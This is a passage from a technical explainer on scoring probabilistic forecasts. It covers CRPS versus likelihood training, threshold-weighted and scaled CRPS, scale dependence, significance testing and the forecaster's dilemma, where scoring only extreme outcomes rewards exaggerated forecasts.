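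A newer paper, *Investigating Calibration Challenges in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, compared the same kinds of loss on electricity prices, which often spike. It trained a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into a flexible one, on each of three losses to forecast the next 24 hourly prices.

| Training loss | CRPS | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
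| Log score | 31.51 | 0.219 |
| CRPS | 24.87 | 0.145 |
| Energy score | 25.08 | 0.156 |

As expected, CRPS training gave the best CRPS, and it also improved calibration by a third. The forecasts still showed clear signs of bias or overconfidence. A model that fed a network's point forecasts into linear quantile regressions did far better than any of the three, with a CRPS of 16.87 and a calibration error of 0.107. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the choice between the CRPS and likelihood. The comparison did not separate price spikes from ordinary hours, so it cannot show whether robustness to outliers caused the improvement from CRPS training.

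### Tails that are too light

Zheng and Sun want a model to follow the overall structure of the data rather than its anomalies. This is the wrong goal for a forecaster when the anomalies are floods or price spikes.

In the earlier example, errors have a standard deviation of 1 on 95% of days and 5 on the remaining, critical days, and the forecaster cannot tell the days apart in advance. Training a normal forecast on the log score gives a spread of 1.48, and training it on the CRPS gives 1.08. The 95% intervals of the CRPS-trained forecast cover 93% of all outcomes, close to the stated rate, but only 33% of those on critical days, compared with 44% for the forecast trained on the log score. Its 99.9% intervals miss 2.4% of outcomes, 24 times the stated rate. Training on the log score does not solve the problem either, with 1.6% of outcomes missed, because no single normal distribution fits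 both kinds of day.

Even with a suitable family of distributions, the CRPS contains little information about the tail. *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012) fitted peak wind speeds with a generalized extreme value distribution, which has a separate parameter for the shape of the tail. The likelihood and CRPS estimates differed by less than two standard errors, but the CRPS changed less sharply with the shape parameter, so it constrained the tail less.

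Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, found the same weakness in simulated data. They drew 1,000 values from a mixture of a normal distribution and a heavy-tailed one, then tried to recover the normal's mean and the heaviness of the tail. The CRPS identified the mean precisely but could not identify the tail parameter when both were unknown. The threshold-weighted CRPS (twCRPS), which counts only the thresholds above a chosen level, here the 90th percentile, was fairly precise about the tail but inconclusive about the mean.

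### Training on the upper tail

These results suggest training directly on the twCRPS. Wessel and colleagues did so for wind speeds forecast 48 hours ahead at 124 British weather stations. Their linear model turned the mean and spread of an 18-member ensemble into a normal or logistic distribution cut off at zero. They trained it on 21 months of data and tested it on the following 15.

With the threshold at each station's 90th percentile, training on the twCRPS improved the twCRPS on new data by about 1.3% on average, and by up to 2.5% in one group of stations. It also made the probabilities of winds well above the threshold more reliable. However, the ordinary CRPS of the normal version worsened by 3.64%. Larger gains in the tail generally came with larger losses elsewhere, which the researchers call a body-tail trade-off.

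The trade-off arises because the model has few parameters. A setting that raises the upper tail also changes the forecasts for light winds, and the twCRPS gives no penalty for errors among them. Two compromises reduced the damage:

- Training on the CRPS plus 20 times the twCRPS kept nearly all the gain in the tail and cut the loss in CRPS to 1.58%.
- Averaging the two trained forecasts, with 60% of the weight on the CRPS-trained one, kept most of the gain and avoided most of the loss. A forecaster can change this weight later without retraining.

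The method also needs many extremes to learn from. Training on single stations did little to improve the twCRPS, and the gains became consistent only when the researchers pooled enough stations. Consistent gains required more stations for the 90th percentile than for the 80th.

Wessel and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which multiplied the CRPS of each case by a weight that grew with the observed wind speed. On the test cases with high winds, the resulting model had a 26% better CRPS than the standard one. Over all cases, however, its forecasts of whether the wind would pass the threshold had an 18% worse Brier score, because it predicted high winds far too often. The twCRPS avoids this problem because it weights thresholds, which do not depend on the outcome, so it remains proper.

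A more flexible model may reduce the trade-off. In *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules*, Hakvoort, François and colleagues (2025) forecast winter winds at Dutch stations with linear models and with convolutional neural networks, which take a map of forecast winds around each station as input. They trained on a CRPS whose weight rises smoothly with wind speed, and tuned the shape of the weight to balance the unweighted CRPS against a twCRPS for winds above 12 metres per second.

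Training the linear models with a loss that counted only winds above 12 metres per second improved their forecasts above 15 metres per second, but made the Brier score for moderate winds up to about 50% worse than after ordinary CRPS training. The neural networks with a tuned weight gave better forecasts above 12 metres per second and almost equally good ones below it.

This is encouraging, but the tuned weight for the networks was nearly flat, rising only from about 1.2 at 0 metres per second to 1.9 at 20. In a linear model, the same weight gave almost the same forecasts as ordinary CRPS training, so the loss may be small partly because the networks' training changed so little. Above 17 metres per second, the linear model trained only on high winds was still the best, but few observations are that high, and the scores were already very uncertain above 15.

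### Penalising unreliable tails directly

A forecast can have a good twCRPS and still give unreliable probabilities for extremes, because the score also rewards distinguishing one day from another. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a penalty for miscalibration in the tail to the training loss. The penalty compares the forecast frequency and sizes of winds above 12.5 metres per second, about the 97.5th percentile, with those observed in the training data.

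They used the same British stations, now forecasting 72 hours ahead, and three models of increasing flexibility. The first was the linear model, the second a neural network that outputs a normal distribution cut off at zero, and the third a generative network that simulates outcomes without assuming any family of distributions. After ordinary CRPS training, all three produced unreliable forecasts of extreme winds. The linear model looked well calibrated overall, but its upper tail was too light.

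Greater flexibility did not remove the problem. The team trained each network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. The CRPS and overall calibration barely varied between runs, but tail calibration ranged from reasonable to very poor for the second model and was poor in every run for the third. Picking the run with the best CRPS therefore does little to ensure good tail calibration.

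The table shows how each addition to the loss changed the results on new data, compared with training on the CRPS alone. Positive numbers are improvements, and the numbers for the two networks are averages over the 100 runs.

| Model | Added to the CRPS | CRPS | twCRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail penalty | −4.8% | −1.2% | −187% | +65% |
| Linear | twCRPS | −0.1% | +0.1% | −14% | +45% |
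| Neural network | Tail penalty | −0.1% | −0.7% | −16% | +2% |
| Neural network | twCRPS | −0.1% | +0.3% | +10% | +49% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | −1.0% | −2.0% | −42% | +57% |
| Generative network | twCRPS | −0.2% | +0.4% | +1% | +49% |

The tail penalty improved tail calibration in the linear and generative models, but it worsened the ordinary CRPS, the twCRPS and overall calibration in all three models. The linear model's overall calibration error rose by 187%, but it was small to begin with, and the improvement in the tail was larger in absolute terms. Still, the worse twCRPS means that forecasts above the threshold became more reliable but less useful for telling days apart, an ability that a calibration penalty does not reward.

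Adding the twCRPS gave the better trade-off in this test, reducing tail miscalibration by 45% to 49% and worsening the CRPS by no more than about 0.2%. Both additions also made tail calibration much more consistent across the 100 runs. They helped most in runs whose tails had been poorly calibrated, and sometimes did slight harm where the tails were already well calibrated.

The penalty has to cover how often extremes occur as well as how large they are. When Wessel and colleagues penalised only errors in the sizes of winds above the threshold, the networks moved a large amount of probability beyond it. The sizes then looked right, but the predicted frequency of such winds was far too high.

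## Can a few extreme time steps decide the average score?

Evaluators usually rank models by their average score over all time steps. A few extreme steps can decide that ranking, because the same relative error produces a larger CRPS and RMSE when outcomes are more volatile. Scaled scores, normalisation and log transforms change how much each step counts, and a significance test can show whether a ranking depends on only a few steps.

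### The same relative error at quiet and volatile steps

Suppose outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 at quiet steps and 10 at volatile ones. A forecaster always issues a normal distribution with the correct spread but a mean half a standard deviation too high. Relative to the spread, this bias is the same at every step. The table shows how much the bias raises each expected score above its best possible value.

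| Score | Quiet step | Volatile step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.25 | 25 | 100 |
| Absolute error | 0.098 | 0.98 | 10 |
| CRPS | 0.070 | 0.70 | 10 |
| Log score | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Scaled CRPS (SCRPS) | 0.062 | 0.062 | 1 |

Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, proved the general rule. Let the true distribution have scale $\sigma$, and let the forecast miss its centre and scale by a small fraction $t$ of $\sigma$. The expected score then exceeds the best possible one by approximately

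$$C\,t^2\,\sigma^b,$$

where $C$ depends on the shape of the distribution and the direction of the error. The exponent $b$ is 2 for squared error, 1 for the absolute error and the CRPS, and 0 for the log score and the SCRPS. Bolin and Wallin call a score with $b=0$ *locally scale invariant*. They do not ask for a score whose value is the same at every scale, because it would ignore sharpness.

If 1% of steps have ten times the usual spread, and the relative errors are the same everywhere, those steps contribute 9% of the excess CRPS and 50% of the excess squared error. If they have 30 times the usual spread, the shares are 23% and 90%.

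### One outlier and one predictable variable

Bolin and Wallin show how this can change a ranking with an example in which two models, A and B, each forecast two variables with normal distributions. For the first variable, both forecasts have mean 0, but the standard deviation is 0.01 for A and 0.1 for B. For the second, A has mean 5 and standard deviation 0.8, and B has mean 4.9 and standard deviation 0.85. The outcomes are 0 and 0.5. Both models centre their first forecast on the outcome, but A's is ten times as sharp. Both miss the second outcome by more than five standard deviations. The log scores here include the constant 0.92.

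| | CRPS, A | CRPS, B | Log score, A | Log score, B | SCRPS, A | SCRPS, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First variable | 0.002 | 0.023 | −3.69 | −1.38 | −1.54 | −0.38 |
| Second variable | 4.05 | 3.92 | 16.52 | 14.15 | 4.93 | 4.57 |
| Average | 2.03 | 1.97 | 6.41 | 6.39 | 1.70 | 2.09 |

B has the better average CRPS and log score, although A is much better on the first variable and the two are about equally bad on the second. In *Scale dependence*, an earlier version of the paper, Bolin and Wallin (2019) traced the two results to different causes. The CRPS is in the units of the outcome, so A's forecast for the first variable, though ten times sharper, gives it an advantage of only 0.021, while B's slightly closer and slightly wider forecast for the second gives it an advantage of 0.128. The log score fully rewards A's sharpness, but its penalty for an outlier grows with the square of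 the outlier's distance from the forecast.

Changing the second outcome from 0.5 to 0.6 would reverse the log score's ranking and give A the better average. The SCRPS ranks A ahead here, but it is also sensitive to outliers and would rank B ahead if the second outcome were below about −11.5.

Local scale invariance applies only to small errors, so a few steps can dominate the log score too. In another example, Bolin and Wallin drew 2,000 outcomes, about seven in eight with a variance of 0.57 and the rest with a variance of 4. A "confident" forecaster issued the narrow distribution every time, and a "climatological" forecaster issued the correct mixture of the two. The confident forecaster had a slightly better average CRPS (0.54 against 0.55) but a worse log score (1.52 against 1.36). Its forecasts are correct at the low-variance steps, so its whole loss relative to a perfect forecaster comes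 from the high-variance steps.

### How much a few steps can weigh

Bolin and Wallin also tested the scores on simulated series with changing volatility. The outcome at each step is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $e^{X_t}$, where

$$X_t = 0.95\,X_{t-1} + \text{noise with standard deviation } 0.5.$$

The forecaster knows $X_t$ but may use the wrong overall multiplier for the spread. The correct multiplier is 1. Bolin and Wallin simulated 500 series of 600 steps and checked, for each series, whether the correct multiplier had a better average score than both $1+\Delta$ and $1-\Delta$, with $\Delta$ up to 0.5. It did so about equally often under the log score and the SCRPS, and considerably less often under the CRPS.

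In this model, the long-run standard deviation of $X_t$ is 1.6, so the spread exceeds 23 times its median at one step in 40. The most volatile 5% of steps account for about 48% of the expected total CRPS of a correct forecast and about 94% of its expected squared error. In a test of 600 steps, about 30 steps would therefore contribute nearly half of the average CRPS. Because the CRPS is proper, the correct model would still score best with enough data, but few real test sets are long enough to rely on that.

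In real data, too, a small share of the observations can contribute much of the average score. Bolin and Wallin fitted a regression model to daily pedestrian counts on 227 street segments in Stockholm. Leaving out about 20 of the streets with the highest expected counts halved the average CRPS, while the average SCRPS changed much less.

### The scaled CRPS

The SCRPS uses the same two distances as the CRPS. With $X$ and $X'$ as independent draws from the forecast, and with lower scores better, it is

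$$\mathrm{SCRPS}(F,y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}|X-y|}{\mathbb{E}|X-X'|} + \tfrac12\log \mathbb{E}|X-X'|.$$

The first term measures the error relative to the forecast's spread. On its own, it would reward forecasters for exaggerating the spread, but the logarithm penalises this.

Let $m = \tfrac12\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$ be the average CRPS that forecasters expect if their forecast is right. The SCRPS is, up to a constant, half of $\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)/m + \log m$. If the best achievable expected CRPS is $c$, the expected value of this sum is at least $c/m + \log m$, which is lowest at $m=c$. Exaggerating or understating the spread can therefore only worsen the expected score, and Bolin and Wallin proved that the SCRPS is strictly proper. Applying the same construction to the squared error of the mean gives the log score for normal forecasts.

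The SCRPS is as easy to calculate from an ensemble as the CRPS, but it has some disadvantages:

- Unlike the CRPS, it cannot score a point forecast, because the denominator is zero.
- It also fails when all members of an ensemble agree, for example when every member forecasts no rain. Adding a small constant inside the logarithm and the denominator avoids this, but the scores then depend on the constant.
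- It still grows linearly with the distance of an outlier, as in the two-variable example.

*Fast and robust cross-validation-based scoring rule inference for spatial statistics*, the study of spatial outliers discussed in the previous section, includes a compromise that Ólafsdóttir and colleagues call the root score. As a loss it is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}|X-y|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}|X-X'|}}.$$

The penalty for a given relative error grows with the square root of the scale, so a step with ten times the spread counts about three times as much. It would count ten times as much under the CRPS and the same under the SCRPS.

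### The robust CRPS

Bolin and Wallin's other modification limits the influence of outliers. The *robust CRPS* treats any distance above a chosen cap $c$ as equal to $c$:

$$\mathrm{rCRPS}(F,y) = \mathbb{E}\min(|X-y|,c) - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\min(|X-X'|,c).$$

The score is still proper and can never exceed $c$, so one bad reading cannot dominate the average. In a simulation on spatial data, Bolin and Wallin added a large random error to one of 100 observations. This made every score more likely to favour a wrong model, but the capped scores were affected less. Bolin and Wallin suggest a capped version of the SCRPS for data of this kind.

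The cap is a poor choice when the outliers are real extremes, because a forecast that misses a flood by twice the cap scores about the same as one that misses by twenty times the cap. It also gives little protection against outliers at quiet steps, where a value may be many standard deviations out and still fall below the cap. Ideally the cap would depend on the true spread at each step, but nobody knows that spread in advance.

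The ranking can also depend on the cap. In the two-variable example, A has the better robust CRPS with a cap of 1, but B's is very slightly better with a cap of 2. Bolin and Wallin conjecture that no score can be both locally scale invariant and bounded in this way.

### When volatile steps should count for more

Bolin and Wallin accept that scale dependence is useful when the evaluator cares more about highly variable observations. Case counts during an epidemic are an example. A forecast that is 10% too high is wrong by 100 cases in a county that expects 1,000 and by one case in a county that expects 10. An agency that distributes hospital beds across the state should care far more about the error of 100, and the CRPS penalizes that error more heavily. If each county plans its own response, weighting the counties equally makes more sense.

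Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, argue for weighting places equally when scoring forecasts of extreme rainfall. Infrastructure in wet areas has adapted to heavier rain than infrastructure in dry ones, so accuracy matters equally in both. They care only about large events, so full scale invariance is stricter than they need. Instead, they apply the SCRPS construction to the threshold-weighted CRPS, which makes the weights equal across places for those events.

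Within a single time series, the CRPS gives more weight to volatile steps because their outcomes are more uncertain, but these may not be the steps where errors do the most harm. A modest rise in demand on a day when a power line is out may be more dangerous than a large swing on a normal day. Evaluators who want to emphasise certain steps should choose the weights deliberately, which a later section covers.

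### Averages over many series

The same problem arises when a benchmark averages over series of different sizes. In the Erbil data, a home that often uses more than 100 kWh a day would influence the average CRPS far more than a home that uses 10. Benchmarks therefore usually normalise the scores, but there are several ways to do this, and they measure different things.

- Dividing the total score over all series by the total of the absolute outcomes gives a number without units, but leaves the large series as dominant as before.
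- Dividing each series' score by that series' typical size and then averaging gives the series roughly equal weight. Within each series, the volatile steps still dominate.
- Adding the series together before scoring, as in the measure called CRPS-sum, tests only the forecast of the total. Errors in different series can cancel out.

In *ProbTS*, a benchmark of neural forecasting models, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) use normalised versions of the MAE and the CRPS. They found earlier papers hard to compare because some reported point errors on standardised data, before converting the forecasts back to the original units, and others mainly reported CRPS-sum. Readers should therefore check the normalisation before comparing two published tables.

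The divisor should come from data available before the forecast period, because otherwise an extreme outcome raises the divisor and reduces its own weight. In the earlier demand example, demand is 100 on 95% of days and 300 on the other 5%, the peak days. If a forecaster gives the peak a probability $p$, the CRPS is $200p^2$ on ordinary days and $200(1-p)^2$ on peak days. If the evaluator divides each day's score by that day's demand, the forecaster gets the best average score by reporting a peak probability of 1.7% instead of 5%. The distortion is smaller if the divisor is the average demand over a longer test period, which varies less, and it disappears if the divisor is the average demand in the training data.

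### Scoring after a log transform

Another option is to take the logarithm of the outcome and of every ensemble member or quantile, and to calculate the CRPS from these. A forecast that is twice the outcome then has the same error whether the outcome is 10 or 1,000. Substituting $u = \log x$ in the definition of the CRPS gives

$$\mathrm{CRPS}_{\log}(F,y) = \int_0^\infty \big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\big)^2\,\frac{dx}{x}.$$

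The CRPS of log-transformed values is a threshold-weighted CRPS with weight $1/x$ at each threshold $x$, and it remains proper. In the demand example, the distance between 100 and 300 becomes $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ instead of 200, and the best probability to report is still 5%.

The log transform suits quantities that grow by percentages, such as case counts. It suits a study of extremes less well because it gives the highest thresholds the least weight. It also does not help when volatility changes but the level stays the same. If a price stays near 100 but starts to swing ten times as widely, forecast errors will still become much larger on the log scale.

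Zeros need special treatment, usually adding 1 before taking the logarithm. A point forecast of 3 when the outcome is 0 then has the same error as a forecast of 4,003 when the outcome is 1,000. For series with many small counts, most of the score may therefore come from unimportant differences. The log transform does not work for quantities that can be negative, such as temperatures in degrees Celsius or some electricity prices.

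### Skill scores

A skill score expresses a forecast's improvement over a reference forecast, such as the long-run distribution or last week's values. For a loss, the usual form is

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{average score of the forecast}}{\text{average score of the reference}},$$

so 0 means no improvement and 1 is a perfect forecast. If the reference forecast also has larger errors at volatile steps, dividing by its score seems to correct for their difficulty. But Bolin and Wallin point out that skill scores are in general improper, even when the underlying score is proper.

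This is because the reference's score also depends on the outcome. Suppose the reference in the demand example always forecasts 110. Its CRPS is 10 on ordinary days and 190 on peak days. If the evaluator calculates the skill for each day and averages the results, a peak day has a nineteenth of the weight of an ordinary one. The forecaster then gets the best expected score by reporting a peak probability of about 0.3%, although the true probability is 5%.

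The problem is much smaller when the evaluator averages the model's and the reference's scores over a long test period before dividing. With one test set and one reference, every model has the same divisor, so the skill scores rank models exactly as the average scores do. The distortion returns when evaluators average skill over many short periods or small regions, where a single extreme can change the divisor.

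Averaging ratios causes a further problem. If a model has half the reference's score on one dataset and twice its score on another, the mean ratio is 1.25, which suggests that the model is worse. Swapping the model and the reference also gives 1.25, so each appears worse than the other. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 in both cases.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

None of these choices shows whether a difference between two average scores is larger than chance would produce. The most common test for this is named after the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano, who published it in 1995. At each step $t$, the evaluator subtracts model B's score from model A's to get a difference $d_t$. Over $n$ steps, the test statistic is

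$$\mathrm{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\tfrac1n\big(\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\gamma_k\big)}},$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean difference, $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\hat\gamma_k$ is their covariance with the differences $k$ steps earlier. If the two models have the same expected score, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

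Suppose A's score is better by 0.1 at 99 steps, and B's is better by 20 at the remaining step. B's average is then better by 0.10. But the standard deviation of the differences is 2, so the standard error of the mean is 0.2 and the test statistic is only 0.5. The difference is not significant, because B's lead comes from one step.

Making that step more extreme would not help B much. As its difference grows, the mean and the standard error grow together, so the statistic approaches 1. If $k$ independent steps with equally large differences dominate the average, the statistic is about $\sqrt{k}$, so it takes at least four such steps to reach significance. But the normal approximation is poor in such cases, so a value just above 1.96 that comes from four or five steps is weak evidence.

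The choice of score also affects the power of the Diebold–Mariano test. In the volatility simulation, Bolin and Wallin counted how often the test found the correct model significantly better than the alternatives. It did so less often with the CRPS than with the log score or the SCRPS, and the gap was even larger than in how often each score gave the correct model the better average.

### Resampling blocks of time steps

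Resampling shows more directly how much a ranking depends on a few steps. The evaluator draws steps at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new sample is as long as the original, then recalculates the average difference. After repeating this several thousand times, the evaluator counts how often the ranking reverses. In the example with 100 steps, the probability that a sample misses the one decisive step is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, and A wins whenever that happens.

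Resampling single days is misleading when extremes cluster. Suppose B's advantage on a 100-day test set comes from five consecutive days of one heatwave. If the evaluator draws 100 single days with replacement, the sample misses all five with probability $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, so B's lead looks secure even though the test set contains just one heatwave. If the evaluator instead cuts the series into ten blocks of ten days, with the heatwave inside one block, and draws ten whole blocks with replacement, the sample misses the heatwave with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%.

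Blocks should be long enough to contain a whole event, including any period afterwards when the forecasts remain too wide. Longer blocks mean fewer blocks to draw from, however, and with fewer than about ten the results are unreliable. If the same event affects several series, as hurricanes did in the Florida counties, the evaluator should draw the same dates for all of them.

A plot of the differences over time also helps show which steps decide a ranking. For the CRPS, the earlier version of Bolin and Wallin's paper recommends splitting each score into the part that the forecaster expected, $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$, and the remainder. The expected part does not use the outcome, so it does not measure how well the model fits. If the forecasts are calibrated, the remainder averages about zero, so a long run of large positive remainders suggests that the forecasts in that period were worse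 than the forecaster expected.

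## Why does scoring only the extreme cases mislead?

Scoring forecasts only at the time steps where an extreme event occurred favours forecasters who exaggerate the chance of one, even when the score itself is proper. Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma*, because forecasters must choose between an honest forecast and a good score. The problem comes from outcome selection, which means choosing the cases to score by looking at what happened.

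### A forecast that is always 2.5 too high

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes. Each is the sum of a predictable part $\mu$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3, and unpredictable noise with variance 2/3. Taken together, the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution. Three forecasters compete:

- The "perfect" forecaster knows $\mu$ each time and issues a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 2/3, the best possible forecast.
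- The "unconditional" forecaster issues the standard normal distribution every time.
- The "extremist" also knows $\mu$, but issues a normal distribution with mean $\mu + 2.5$ and variance 2/3.

The table shows their average scores over all cases and over the cases where the outcome exceeded 1.64, which are the top 5%.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all | CRPS, top 5% | Squared error, all | Squared error, top 5% | Log score, all | Log score, top 5% |
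|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.99 | 4.30 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 6.96 | 1.61 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

Over all cases, the extremist's squared error is ten times that of the perfect forecaster. But on the top 5%, the extremist scores best on all three measures. A longer simulation would not change this, because the expected squared errors on the selected cases are about 1.55 for the extremist and 2.17 for the perfect forecaster.

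### Why an ideal forecast falls short of selected extremes

An outcome of 2 could come from a day when the predictable part was 2 and the noise was zero. Such days are very rare, because 2 is about 3.5 standard deviations from the mean of $\mu$. Far more often, $\mu$ was moderately high and the noise supplied the rest. When both parts are normal, they share the outcome on average in proportion to their variances, so

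$$\mathbb{E}[\mu \mid Y=y] = \frac{1/3}{1/3+2/3}\,y = \frac{y}{3}.$$

Outcomes above 1.64 average 2.06. On those days the perfect forecaster's means average 0.69, a third of that, so they are about 1.4 too low. The extremist's means average 3.19, which is 1.1 too high and so slightly closer. On these days, adding to the perfect forecaster's means any positive constant up to about 2.7, twice the shortfall, lowers the expected squared error.

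The perfect forecaster has made no mistake, because on days when the forecast mean is 0.69, the outcomes average 0.69. The days in the top 5% are mostly days when the noise happened to be large, and nobody could have identified them in advance.

If the outcomes have variance 1 and a share $\sigma^2$ of it is unpredictable, the shortfall is $\sigma^2$ times the average selected outcome. It therefore grows as the threshold rises. With $\sigma^2 = 2/3$:

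| Outcomes selected | Average outcome | Average mean of the perfect forecast | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 (top 50%) | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Above 1.64 (top 5%) | 2.06 | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| Above 2.33 (top 1%) | 2.67 | 0.89 | 1.78 |
| Above 3 (top 0.13%) | 3.28 | 1.09 | 2.19 |

An evaluator who looks only at record values will therefore find even larger underprediction and may conclude that the model fails just when it is needed.

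Coverage suffers in the same way. The perfect forecaster's 95% intervals cover 95% of all outcomes but only about 67% of the top 5%.

### The best report when outcomes set the weights

Lerch and colleagues also explain the dilemma with a result by the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan. Suppose an evaluator multiplies a proper score $S_0(F, y)$ by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome. If the outcome has density $g$, the expected score of a forecast $F$ is

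$$\int w(y)\,g(y)\,S_0(F,y)\,dy = c\int h(y)\,S_0(F,y)\,dy, \qquad h(y) = \frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{c}, \qquad c=\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz.$$

The integral on the right is the expected value of $S_0$ when outcomes have density $h$, which is the true density multiplied by the weight and rescaled. Because $S_0$ is proper, the best report is $h$. Unless the weight is constant, $h$ differs from the forecaster's belief, so the weighted score is improper.

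Scoring only the extremes gives outcomes above a threshold a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. Leaving the other cases out instead of scoring them zero multiplies every forecaster's average by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. Under this weighting, the forecast with the best expected score puts all its probability above the threshold, however unlikely the event is. In the simulation, when $\mu = 0$ the true probability of an outcome above 1.64 is about 2%, but the forecast with the best expected score assigns it 100% and has a mean of 1.94.

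In the earlier demand example, demand is 100 on 95% of days and 300 on the rest. If the evaluator scores only the peak days, a forecaster who always announces 300 gets a perfect CRPS of 0, while the honest forecaster gets 180.5. Over all days, the expected CRPS is 190 for the forecaster who always announces 300 and 9.5 for the honest forecaster.

Gneiting proved the equivalent result for point forecasts. Under squared error with outcome weights, the best point forecast is

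$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y\,w(Y)]}{\mathbb{E}[w(Y)]}.$$

When squared error is scored only on outcomes above a threshold, the best forecast is the mean of those outcomes. Milder weights distort the forecast less. For a household with mean daily consumption of 22 kWh and a standard deviation of 10 kWh, weighting each squared error by that day's consumption moves the best forecast from 22 to about 26.5 kWh.

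The same rule explains why dividing each day's CRPS by that day's demand, a weight of $1/y$, rewards forecasts that give peaks too low a probability. It also explains why Wessel and colleagues' model predicted too many high winds when the weights grew with the observed wind speed.

Scoring only large movements in both directions rewards excessive spread instead of bias. This happens when an evaluator runs an outlier detector on the test data and scores only the flagged steps. Suppose the outcomes are standard normal and the evaluator keeps those beyond ±1.96. The forecast with the best expected score then puts no probability between these limits and has a standard deviation of 2.36. A forecaster who can issue only normal distributions also gains from exaggerating the spread. Doubling the correct spread improves the expected CRPS by about 18% on the selected steps but worsens it by 16% over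 all steps.

### When the effect is small

The shortfall is proportional to the unpredictable share of the variance, so it is small for events that can be predicted well. Lerch and colleagues repeated the simulation with different amounts of noise but the same overall distribution of outcomes. When there was little noise, the perfect forecaster also scored best on the top 5%. The extremist, with its bias of 2.5, has a lower squared error than the perfect forecaster on those cases only if noise makes up more than about 61% of the variance. In the main simulation it made up two thirds.

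With less noise, a smaller exaggeration can still improve the score. If noise makes up 10% of the variance, the perfect forecast falls short of the top 5% by about 0.2, and any upward bias below 0.4 reduces the squared error on those cases. Selecting cases by outcome would then no longer favor an absurd forecast, but it could still reverse the ranking of two good models that differ by a small bias.

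Lerch and colleagues name macroeconomics and seismology as fields where low predictability makes the dilemma severe. For the same reason, the dilemma should affect weather forecasts made ten days ahead more than those made one day ahead.

### Sorting cases by outcome

Evaluators can run into the problem without discarding any cases. In *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, Tichy (2023) asks what an ideal forecast should have predicted, on average, for a grocery item that sold 1,234 times in a day. For a high-selling item, the correct answer is usually lower than the intuitive 1,234, because some items sell well by luck even when the forecast is calibrated.

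*You should not have always known better*, a post from Blue Yonder, the supply-chain software company that employs Tichy, illustrates this with a calibrated forecast of daily T-shirt sales. Its table groups the same days first by actual sales and then by predicted sales.

| Group | Grouped by actual sales: observed mean | Grouped by actual sales: predicted mean | Grouped by predicted sales: observed mean | Grouped by predicted sales: predicted mean |
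|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.80 | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.27 |
| Medium | 5.12 | 4.60 | 5.25 | 5.23 |
| Fast | 13.88 | 11.04 | 12.86 | 12.95 |

The forecast seems to overpredict slow days and underpredict fast ones when days are grouped by actual sales, but it shows no meaningful bias when they are grouped by predicted sales. An analyst who stretched the forecasts to correct the apparent bias in the first grouping would make a calibrated forecast worse.

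If a product's daily sales always follow a Poisson distribution with mean 5, the correct forecast is 5 every day. Days with fewer than five sales average 3.0 and days with more than five average 7.3, so the forecast looks too high on the low-sales days and too low on the high-sales days, even though it is correct. Similarly, the forecast was too high for every item that sold nothing, because expected sales cannot be below zero.

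Tichy derives the average prediction that a calibrated forecaster would have made for a given outcome. If $r$ is the predicted sales rate and $s$ the number sold, Bayes' rule gives

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid s] = \frac{\int r\,P(s \mid r)\,P(r)\,dr}{\int P(s \mid r)\,P(r)\,dr}.$$

The answer depends on $P(r)$, the distribution of rates across all products, and generally differs from $s$. The result $y/3$ in the simulation is the version of this formula for normal distributions. Whether a figure was probably over- or underpredicted therefore depends on context. Selling ten cars in a day is extraordinary for a small luxury dealer, so the forecast was probably lower, whereas selling ten bottles of orange juice in a day is poor for a supermarket, so the forecast was probably higher.

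Tichy recommends grouping cases by the prediction and comparing the average outcome in each group with the average prediction. For example, days with a predicted mean of 13 should have outcomes that average 13. Blue Yonder extends this to grouping by any information available when the forecaster issued the prediction, such as the day of the week or a planned promotion.

### Choosing cases by the forecasts

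Grouping cases by prediction is a sound way to check one forecaster's calibration. It is less safe for choosing which cases to include when comparing forecasters, because they control their own predictions. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that compares an automated system A with a more expensive system B, whose operators see A's forecast before issuing their own. Both systems forecast mean hourly rainfall, and the agency compares their squared errors only on cases of heavy rain, which it can define in four ways.

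| Cases scored | How a forecaster can exploit the rule |
|---|---|
| At least 20 mm fell | B forecasts the mean rainfall it would expect if 20 mm or more fell, however unlikely that is |
| A or B forecast at least 20 mm | B raises its forecast to 20 mm when it expects this to beat A |
| Either forecast or the rainfall reached 20 mm | B does the same, and issues 19.9 mm on the remaining cases |
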